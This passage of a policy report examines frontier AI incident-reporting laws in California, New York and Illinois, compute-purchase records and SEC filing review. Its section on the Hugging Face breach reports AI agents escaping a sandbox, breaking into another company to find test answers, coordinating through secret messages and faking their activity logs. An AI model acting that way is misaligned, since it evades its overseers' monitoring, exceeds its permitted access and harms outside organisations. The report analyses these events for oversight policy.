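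Developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, but they can report it to any appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES might therefore hear about the most urgent cases from someone else, or wait up to 15 days for its own report.

Developers also have some leeway over when they send the risk summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, quotes the law as requiring a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The developer must communicate its schedule in writing, but the clause doesn't require Cal OES to approve it. The summary covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company with no new assessment may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting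 an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty triggered by a risk assessment can encourage companies to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

California's portal accepts incident reports and risk summaries, but not notices of training runs. Larkmoor, the invented company, could therefore start its 150-day run without telling the state. Its near miss of 9 February, when an agent spent 50 minutes on a server outside its test area, probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt.

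From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents. The report need only cover incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed" since the previous one. If ten incident reports arrived and officials read four, the annual report could describe those four without disclosing that six were unread. The annual report also need not mention the risk summaries.

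### Two positions at Cal OES

Governor Gavin Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The state Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. Cal OES as a whole has 1,914 positions and a budget of about $3 billion.

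The agenda describes the Cal OES money as funding for the two reporting mechanisms and doesn't mention review. Very few companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so two people might have time to read every filing, but they are unlikely to know enough about cybersecurity, virology and machine learning to judge everything in them. They could get some help within Cal OES, which oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and hosts the portal on the centre's part of its website.

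Legislators also seem to have created the duty to review without an estimate of its cost. The Newsom administration told the committee that the original fiscal analysis omitted Cal OES's costs because of late amendments to SB 53.

In March, the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both requests open. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) for 18 May lists changes to the governor's proposals for both departments, none of them about SB 53. This suggests the requests hadn't changed, but neither agenda shows whether the Legislature approved the money or Cal OES filled the posts.

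Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, had moved from Oxford to Cal OES by November 2026, according to the report's author notes. The notes don't give his job, but if it involves SB 53, the office has at least one person who has thought hard about what the filings should contain.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. Staff switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. They confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The sandbox was connected to an internal service that fetched software packages from outside.

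KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents then found a previously unknown flaw in that service and exploited it to gain wider privileges. They moved through other computers on the company's research network until they found one that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods.

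Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew where the attack came from. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The agents also worked together, which nobody had set them up to do. John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, told a hearing on 10 August that agents in separate sandboxes had improvised a way to exchange information through software called Artifactory, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Later that month, the research organisation METR published an independent investigation. It found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news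 site. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

### Was a report due?

A developer must report an event that meets any of the four parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the answer for Hugging Face should apply in all three states, at least as the laws are written.

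Three parts of the definition require actual harm. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* helps to show why the breach doesn't fit them:

- **Unauthorised tampering with a model that causes serious harm.** The agents attacked another company's systems, and nobody is known to have tampered with OpenAI's models. There were no known injuries.
- **A catastrophic risk that comes true.** This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach came nowhere near either figure.
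- **Loss of control that causes harm.** OpenAI had plainly lost control of the agents. But the law also requires injury or, in the Forum's broader summary, major property damage, and the known losses were small.

The remaining part covers a model that deceives its own developer, even if no one is hurt. It applies when the model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

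In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings make the case for deception much stronger, because an agent that fakes its own activity log is deceiving whoever monitors the log.

The condition about evaluations is more disputed. KQED's article treats the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the quoted words better. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks, and no one has shown that the test was also meant to see whether agents would fake logs or break into a real company.

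Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because an incident with small losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The opposite conclusion is also possible, because the condition depends on what an incident demonstrates, and hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody ordered on a real company arguably demonstrate a good deal about that risk. But a company's lawyer could disagree, because "materially" is vague.

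A report was therefore arguably due, and the case for one became stronger once METR published its findings about the logs. Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told the hearing on 10 August, before those findings were public, that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local in a statement that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain which condition the Hugging Face breach did not meet.

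OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed a report under SB 53. The public couldn't easily find out if it had, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. That contact could range from a phone call to a full technical briefing.

A formal report might have added little anyway. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to collect four things:

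- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it involved internal use of the model.

If OpenAI discovered its role by 21 July, its report would have been due by 5 August. By then, the company had published a fuller description on its website.

Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know to judge how worrying the breach was, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been similar incidents before. Earlier incidents are worth asking about because Mission Local reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. SB 53 allows a company to amend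 its report when it learns more but doesn't require it to.

### Incidents at Anthropic

One can at least argue that the Hugging Face case involved deception. The incidents at Anthropic that came to light later are even harder to fit into the definition.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models got into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a connection was open by mistake. Some of these organisations had names very similar to those of the made-up targets in the test. Guru said that the models had believed they were still inside the exercise.

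On that account, the models weren't deceiving Anthropic, so the only part of the definition that doesn't require harm wouldn't apply. One of the models also wasn't a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents that involve smaller models. The state learned of the three break-ins because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't show that they have had no such incidents.

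Many people had expected the law to cover this kind of event. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI systems as examples of what companies would have to report. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* specifically mentioned autonomous cyberattacks. Both left out how much harm such an attack would have to cause.

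At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She was speaking seven months into the law, and Cal OES had no duty to publish anything until 2027. Her committee later listed a hearing for 27 October on how the law was working, titled *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

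### The Attorney General and outside verifiers

Cal OES can pass an incident report to other agencies, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify that companies comply. In the group's view, enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

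The first public dispute began in much this way in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in connection with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local. His lawyers may be able to get answers that Cal OES had no express power to demand, but an investigation that starts after a public scandal can't replace reading filings as they arrive.

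The breach did change opinions about the law. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit that description well. But the state would be sure to learn what developers found only if legislators also required them to report it.

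Newsom went further in an executive order he signed on 18 September, which directs state agencies to recommend ways to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like the Hugging Face attack. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the agencies were also to consider having an independent organisation verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. Depending on how the Legislature writes the requirement, this could mean that someone reads the risk summaries for the first time. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas resemble parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

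California already has part of a system for private verification. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that the industry should not "grade its own homework". The two laws create a supply of approved auditors, but they don't require an auditor to read what Larkmoor sends to Cal OES.

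On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations, which would require outside testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It would also receive reports of more kinds of safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Legislature would have to enact these proposals. If it only widened the definition of a safety incident, Cal OES would have more reports to review, possibly with the same two positions.

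The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues against expanding the law. It says disclosure and incident reports leave companies room to experiment and let the state build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The Carnegie report supports a larger role for the state, but it also describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence now so that later policies are better. It concludes that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

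The Hugging Face breach is a particular problem for the Reason Foundation's argument. A break-in at a real company demonstrates a risk about as clearly as anything short of a disaster can, yet the state concluded that its incident reporting rule didn't cover it. Someone who supports narrow rules could consistently want a much broader duty to report, since a page of facts about a break-in takes a company little effort to write and doesn't restrict what it builds.

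### New York: a list of companies, but no record yet

New York's RAISE Act is too new to show how state officials treat filings. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November and that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. California's reporting section doesn't require registration, so New York officials should find it easier than California's to notice a missing filing.

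When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and give companies 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. The choice of department makes some sense because it supervises banks and insurers, so its managers know how to examine reluctant companies. They are less likely to know how an AI agent escapes from a sandbox, and would need to hire people who do.

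The shorter deadline helps only with incidents that the law covers. New York uses California's definition, so if another company's agents broke into a platform like Hugging Face next February and hurt nobody, that company's lawyers could make the same arguments in New York as in California. A report due in 72 hours would also tend to be less detailed than one due in 15 days. Arnold and Llerena find that none of the state laws requires much more than the date and a brief summary, and recommend giving agencies investigative powers and the authority to refine the rules.

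The New York law required no incident reports before January 2027, so there is no record of review to assess. One early sign of how seriously the new office takes review will be whether it publishes how many people it has hired to read filings. California has not clearly published that number for Cal OES.

### Illinois: an auditor every year from 2028

Illinois relies more on private auditors. Its law, SB 315, was the first in the country to require safety audits by third parties, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028.

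An auditor has to read a company's documents to do the job, so at least one outsider should see more than the company publishes. The auditor can also ask for the logs behind a summary, which an official with only the summary can't do. But the audit may come long after a training run ends. If Larkmoor finishes a run in August 2028 and its auditor arrives the following June, the model could have been in use for ten months before anyone outside the company checked the virology tests.

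How much the audit finds will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only has to confirm that Larkmoor followed its own safety framework, a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass. For example, the statement "We consider our safeguards adequate" would pass if the auditor checked only whether someone at Larkmoor had considered the safeguards.

A good audit also doesn't settle what the state does with its own copies of filings. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of internal use, and give the example of useful information that stays within an Illinois agency. They think the federal government will often be better placed to act on a threat to national security. California has a similar gap, since its clause on passing reports to the federal government covers incident reports and reports from employees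 but doesn't mention the risk summaries. A Cal OES official who found something alarming in a summary would have to work out whether the law allowed them to tell the federal government.

### Could federal law replace the state duties?

CSIS notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Jacobs reports that after California passed SB 53, Senator Ted Cruz pledged to revive his attempt to stop states from making their own AI rules and called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic". AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026) describes later federal proposals that would also override (pre-empt) state laws.

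Companies reasonably complain about filing similar reports in several states, especially when California, New York and Illinois all define an incident the same way. A single federal filing would cost less and could go to people with security clearances. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting scheme, California would no longer have a duty to review incident reports.

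SB 53 already allows a milder form of substitution. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it counts as a violation of SB 53. The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California.

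The test for designation compares what companies must report, but not what officials must do with the reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would cover more kinds of incident than California's law and set a shorter deadline, but wouldn't expressly require anyone to review the reports. If that bill became law, Cal OES could probably designate it as the stricter standard. Larkmoor could then stop sending its incident reports to Cal OES, which must read them, and send them instead to an office that may not have to.

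## How can purchases of computing power be reported and used to check developers' filings?

An official who reads Larkmoor's filing has no other source to check most of it against. But training a very large model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the companies that supply the chips, the building and the electricity keep their own records. If those companies also had to report, the official could compare their figures with Larkmoor's.

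### Who knows what

| Company | What its records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, of which model, and to whom | Who uses them now, since server makers and cloud companies sell or rent many of them on |
| Cloud provider | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | What the customer computed |
| Data-centre owner | Its tenants and how much power each has contracted for | Which chips a tenant installed, if the tenant brings its own |
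| Electricity utility | How much power the site draws, hour by hour | What happens inside the building |

The cloud provider's records are the most useful for checking a filing, because they link a customer to a number of chip-hours. If a developer owns its cluster, an official would have to rely on sales records and electricity use instead. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. A utility has to plan for a load of that size long before anyone switches it on, so it often learns of the cluster first.

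US law requires very little reporting of chips used inside the country. The duties in force mostly concern exports and foreign customers.

### The cluster threshold

BIS's 2024 proposal covered large clusters as well as training runs. To be covered, a cluster had to have a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, according to the Federal Register text. Machines counted as connected even if data between them passed through other machines.

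An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the threshold works out at

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 35 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. To reach 10²⁶, the threshold for a training run, it needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

The number of chips needed to cross the threshold depends on details that BIS only partly settled. It excluded "sparsity", a shortcut in which a chip skips multiplications by zero and which doubles the speed Nvidia can advertise. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company couldn't halve its total by counting them as one. But BIS didn't specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for much of their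 training. At that speed, about 51,000 chips would cross the threshold, so a company with 80,000 could plausibly argue that it was above or below it.

A more serious weakness is that a smaller cluster can reach 10²⁶ by running for longer. Larkmoor's 60,000 rented chips fall below the cluster threshold, yet they would reach 10²⁶ within 49 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A threshold of 2 × 10¹⁹, or about 20,000 H100s, would be better, because a cluster that size needs about five and a half months to reach 10²⁶ at 35 per cent utilisation. More owners would have to report, including some that train nothing, but one short form per cluster is a small burden for a company with 20,000 of these chips.

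The draft was also vague about what a cluster's owner would have to disclose. Biden's order called for each cluster's location and total computing power, but the four subjects listed in BIS's draft all concern models. A cloud company that trained no models might have had little to report on any of them, though BIS could have added questions about location.

Because BIS never finalized the rule, a US company that buys 150,000 chips for a data centre in Texas appears to have no general federal duty to report the purchase.

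### Cloud providers and their customers

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a separate rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A provider would also have had to report when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

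The proposal also covered foreign companies that resold US cloud capacity. They would have had to identify their customers and report such training runs to the US provider, which would have passed the reports to BIS. Without this requirement, a developer could have bought capacity through a reseller, and the provider would have known only the reseller's name.

Companies and others who commented on an earlier notice told BIS that providers did not all collect the same data on new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Some commenters expected malicious users to evade identity checks anyway. An email address is a particularly poor basis for checking a developer's compute purchases, because one developer can open several accounts.

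The rule would have done little to check an American developer. If Larkmoor were a US company renting from a US cloud provider, the provider would have had nothing to report. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and BIS does not appear to have finalized it since. Trump revoked the order behind the reports on training runs in January 2025, but the identity checks were based on an earlier order, from January 2021.

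### Conditions on exports

Export controls give the US government another way to collect such information, often one deal at a time. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has attached customer checks to individual approvals. The administration also announced that licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

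The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the agency's policy on selling certain chips to China. Under its conditions, the company that receives the chips must screen its customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. A seller has to add up its US shipments to show this, so BIS may learn how many chips of a given model went to American customers, though not which customers bought them.

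In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and restricted remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

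The amount is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. That many H100s is less than a hundredth of the 2024 cluster threshold and would need about 12 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS set this limit to keep computing power away from certain customers rather than to find frontier training runs.

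The rule gives suppliers a strong reason to ask data centres about their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checked its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and reads the rule as creating a presumption in such cases that the exporter knows of a violation. Under either reading, a data centre that keeps its customers secret may not get its chips, which is probably a more effective penalty than a fine for filing late.

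The rule also requires suppliers to report some chip purchases. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, according to WilmerHale, they must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. If Larkmoor were American and opened a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier would have to report the chips, but it would not have to report the same chips if they went to Texas.

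WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill has not become law.

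Data centres may also be less candid because BIS now argues that some rental deals have been illegal since 2023, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. A data centre that answers its supplier honestly might be admitting to a past violation. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers above the threshold must also get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

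### Energy reports in Europe

In the EU, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy and water use, among other things, to a European database each year. Since 500 kilowatts can power only a few hundred H100s, any site capable of a frontier training run is far above the minimum.

Many operators sent nothing in the first round. Even with a complete database, officials would learn little about training, because an operator reports the site's energy use for the year and doesn't have to list its AI chips or say which customer used them. Officials could use the figures to find a very large site that no developer had mentioned, and then ask who was using it.

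### Comparing purchases with a filing

Suppose another invented company, Tarnbrook, reports that it carried out no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the first quarter. Records from its chip supplier and data centre show 150,000 H100s running for 90 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, the chips would have performed

150,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is four times the threshold, which is a good reason to ask Tarnbrook what the chips were doing, but it doesn't prove that the filing was false. The records give the total arithmetic on all the chips, whereas the threshold applies to a single run. Tarnbrook may have used the cluster to answer customers' questions, or to train eight separate models with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, none of which it had to report.

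Uncertainty about utilisation can't explain the gap, because average utilisation would have to fall below 9 per cent to bring the total under 10²⁶. Tarnbrook also has to account for enough of the chips. If it says that 70 per cent of the cluster served customers, the other 30 per cent could still have performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The official should therefore ask how many chips the largest single job used, on which dates it ran, and which model it produced.

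The pattern of power use might help a little in telling training apart from serving customers. Customer demand rises and falls over the day, while a pre-training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks. But a company can fill quiet hours with other work. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because a model generating practice attempts does much the same arithmetic as a model answering customers.

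The comparison also checks only the amount of computing power a developer reports. If Tarnbrook had reported a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its filing would have been consistent with the purchase records, but the official could not have learned from those records whether its safety tests were any good.

The comparison works only if one official can see both sets of records and match the names. Larkmoor rents its chips, so the chip maker's records would show only the cloud provider. A usable purchase report would need to list the buyer's ultimate parent, the address where the chips are installed, the chip model, the delivery date and, for rented chips, each large customer. BIS currently receives the export reports, while Cal OES and the AI Office receive safety filings. The FRONTIER Act would put developers' reports in the same department as BIS, which might make matching easier if confidentiality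 rules allowed it.

US investigators have already used a seller's records in a similar way, though to trace where chips went rather than what they were used to train. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month. American agents and Singaporean law enforcement also carried out on-site checks. If sellers had been required to report sales monthly, officials could have had the figures before they suspected Megaspeed.

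### Evidence from outside the filings

Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images and public documents such as construction permits. Cooling equipment is visible from above and indicates roughly how much heat a building can remove, and so how much power it can use. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Tarnbrook's cluster would need 210 megawatts. If Tarnbrook had reported a single 60-megawatt site to the regulator, and images showed enough cooling for 210 megawatts, an official could ask about the difference without relying on any company's records. But a 210-megawatt building might be half empty, have several tenants, or contain newer chips that do more arithmetic with the same power.

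An auditor can check the training run more directly. Tarnbrook's cluster provided 324 million chip-hours in the quarter. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $650 million, which would be hard to keep out of the company's accounts. An auditor could pick hours at random, match the provider's invoices to Tarnbrook's job logs and ask engineers to explain the largest jobs. But Tarnbrook would still supply the logs and would probably be paying the auditor.

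*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes getting evidence from the chips themselves. During training, each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a detailed record of how it trained the model. An inspector would later take a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the declared training to check that it produced those weights. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest that the developer had hidden one.

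A small sample of chips would be enough to detect a run this large. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, Tarnbrook would need about a quarter of its chips for the whole period. An inspector who picked 20 chips at random would miss every chip in the hidden run only about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.75²⁰).

The calculation assumes that Tarnbrook can't alter the fingerprints and that the inspector has a complete list of its chips. If Tarnbrook kept 40,000 chips off the list, no sample would include them, so Shavit's method also depends on good purchase records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) consider security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They think these could eventually provide several largely independent checks, but caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested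 many of the technologies.

For now, a whistleblower may be the best source on what a cluster was doing. An engineer at Tarnbrook could tell an official that the "eight small models" were one large model under eight project names, which no sales record or satellite image would reveal. However, few employees may know enough to report this, and those who see only part of the work can be wrong. A tip is most useful if it identifies the logs the official should demand.

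### Rented, split and foreign chips

A developer that wanted to avoid a purchase report could rent computing power instead of buying it. BIS's 2024 proposal covered anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, and it isn't clear that renting one for three months would count. The cluster's owner would have had to report it, but the proposal didn't expressly require the owner to name its customers.

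Tarnbrook could also split the chips by renting 50,000 H100s from each of three providers, so that no single cluster would reach 10²⁰ at 16-bit speeds. BIS would have added the clusters together only if a network faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them. Slower links make training harder but don't prevent it. A 500-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 27 seconds to send over a link just under the limit. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange the whole model after every step, the chips will sit idle most of the time. If they exchange it only every 100 steps, waiting adds less than 3 per cent to the training time. Researchers have developed training methods that work with infrequent exchanges, though the resulting model may be somewhat worse.

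The November 2026 rule deals with splitting better. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including through digital links. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips whose use changes after delivery. A domestic purchase report could likewise total the chips available to each developer, whoever owned them. Each provider would report its large customers, and an official would add up the three lots of 50,000.

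Foreign computing power is harder to track. The 2024 proposal applied to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, but the definition didn't mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Tarnbrook might have escaped the duty by having a Norwegian subsidiary buy the cluster. A rule based on the ultimate parent company would prevent this, and export records would help enforce it for American chips, but not for chips made in China.

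Export records can also give the wrong location for chips. According to The Korea Times, Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether companies sent servers or chips on from Malaysia to other destinations, contrary to what they declared. If so, an official relying on the original paperwork would list the chips at a site they had already left, and might discover the error only by sending someone to check.

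## What do other filing systems show about whether reports get read?

Purchase records help only officials who also read the developers' filings, and the AI laws are too new to show whether officials will keep reading them. For some older filing systems, auditors or legislators have counted how many filings anyone reviewed.

### Enron's annual reports

Listed companies file annual reports with the SEC, the US securities regulator. The energy company Enron did so every year until December 2001, when it became the largest US company to have gone bankrupt. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' staff report *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) found that the SEC had reviewed none of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997.

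The SEC division that reviewed company filings had about 330 employees, 107 of them accountants, for more than 17,000 companies. Its staff first screened filings to pick out those that deserved a review, and whether they screened a filing depended largely on whether the company needed a decision from the SEC. A company that wants to sell securities generally needs the SEC to declare its paperwork effective first, so staff screened all filings of that kind. Annual reports required no decision, and staff never screened many of them.

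The stock-market boom made this worse because staff reviewed every company's first share offering, and these rose from 805 in 1995 to 1,350 in 2000. The SEC's goal was to review each company's annual report once every three years. In fiscal year 2001 it completed a full or financial review of 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, or 16 per cent. At that rate, it would review each company's report about once every six years.

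The SEC reviewed Enron's reports for 1995, 1996 and 1997 only because Enron or its affiliates had a merger or share offering pending. The review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments. Staff finished reviewing the 1997 report in February 1999 and counted three years from then, so Enron was not due for another review until 2002.

Enron's report for 2000 contained a footnote about deals with companies run by an unnamed senior officer. Readers had to look in a different filing to learn that he was the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In one deal, Enron sold unused fibre-optic capacity for $100 million and booked a profit of $67 million. A reader could have subtracted the profit from the price, seen that a related company had paid about three times what the asset cost Enron, and asked why. Even so, all 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms were recommending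 its shares when news of the misconduct broke.

It is less clear that a review would have saved anyone's money. The Senate staff thought that a review of Enron's 2000 report, filed in April 2001, would probably only have hastened the collapse, but that routine reviews over several years might have caught problems sooner. In a letter to the SEC, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2002) argued that pressing Enron about its 1999 report might have prevented some of the losses.

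The 1997 report supports the staff's caution, because the SEC reviewed it without finding the inaccurate and probably fraudulent figures it already contained. Reviewers did what one SEC employee called a "desk audit", checking whether a document was complete, clear and consistent with other public information. They relied on Enron's auditor to check whether the numbers were true. An official who read Larkmoor's filing this way would see that its two compute estimates agree and would not check further.

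An earlier exchange shows how a review can fail even after someone has read the filing. In January 1992, after months of questions, the SEC told Enron that it would not object to a new accounting method starting in 1992. Within two weeks, Enron wrote back that it would start with 1991 instead and that the effect on earnings was not material. The SEC apparently never replied. According to one press account based on unnamed former employees, the change had raised Enron's 1991 results significantly.

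Congress responded to the scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Section 408 requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years. When the SEC schedules these reviews, it must consider, among others, companies that have materially restated their results, have unusually volatile share prices or have the largest market value, according to the text in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014).

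Section 408's list of priorities might have helped with Enron, because it was one of the biggest companies in the country. Under the old screening criteria, the SEC did not select Enron's report for 2000, despite the company's very fast growth and its change from pipelines to trading. The section's better-known three-year minimum would not have helped, since the SEC was already on course to review Enron in 2002.

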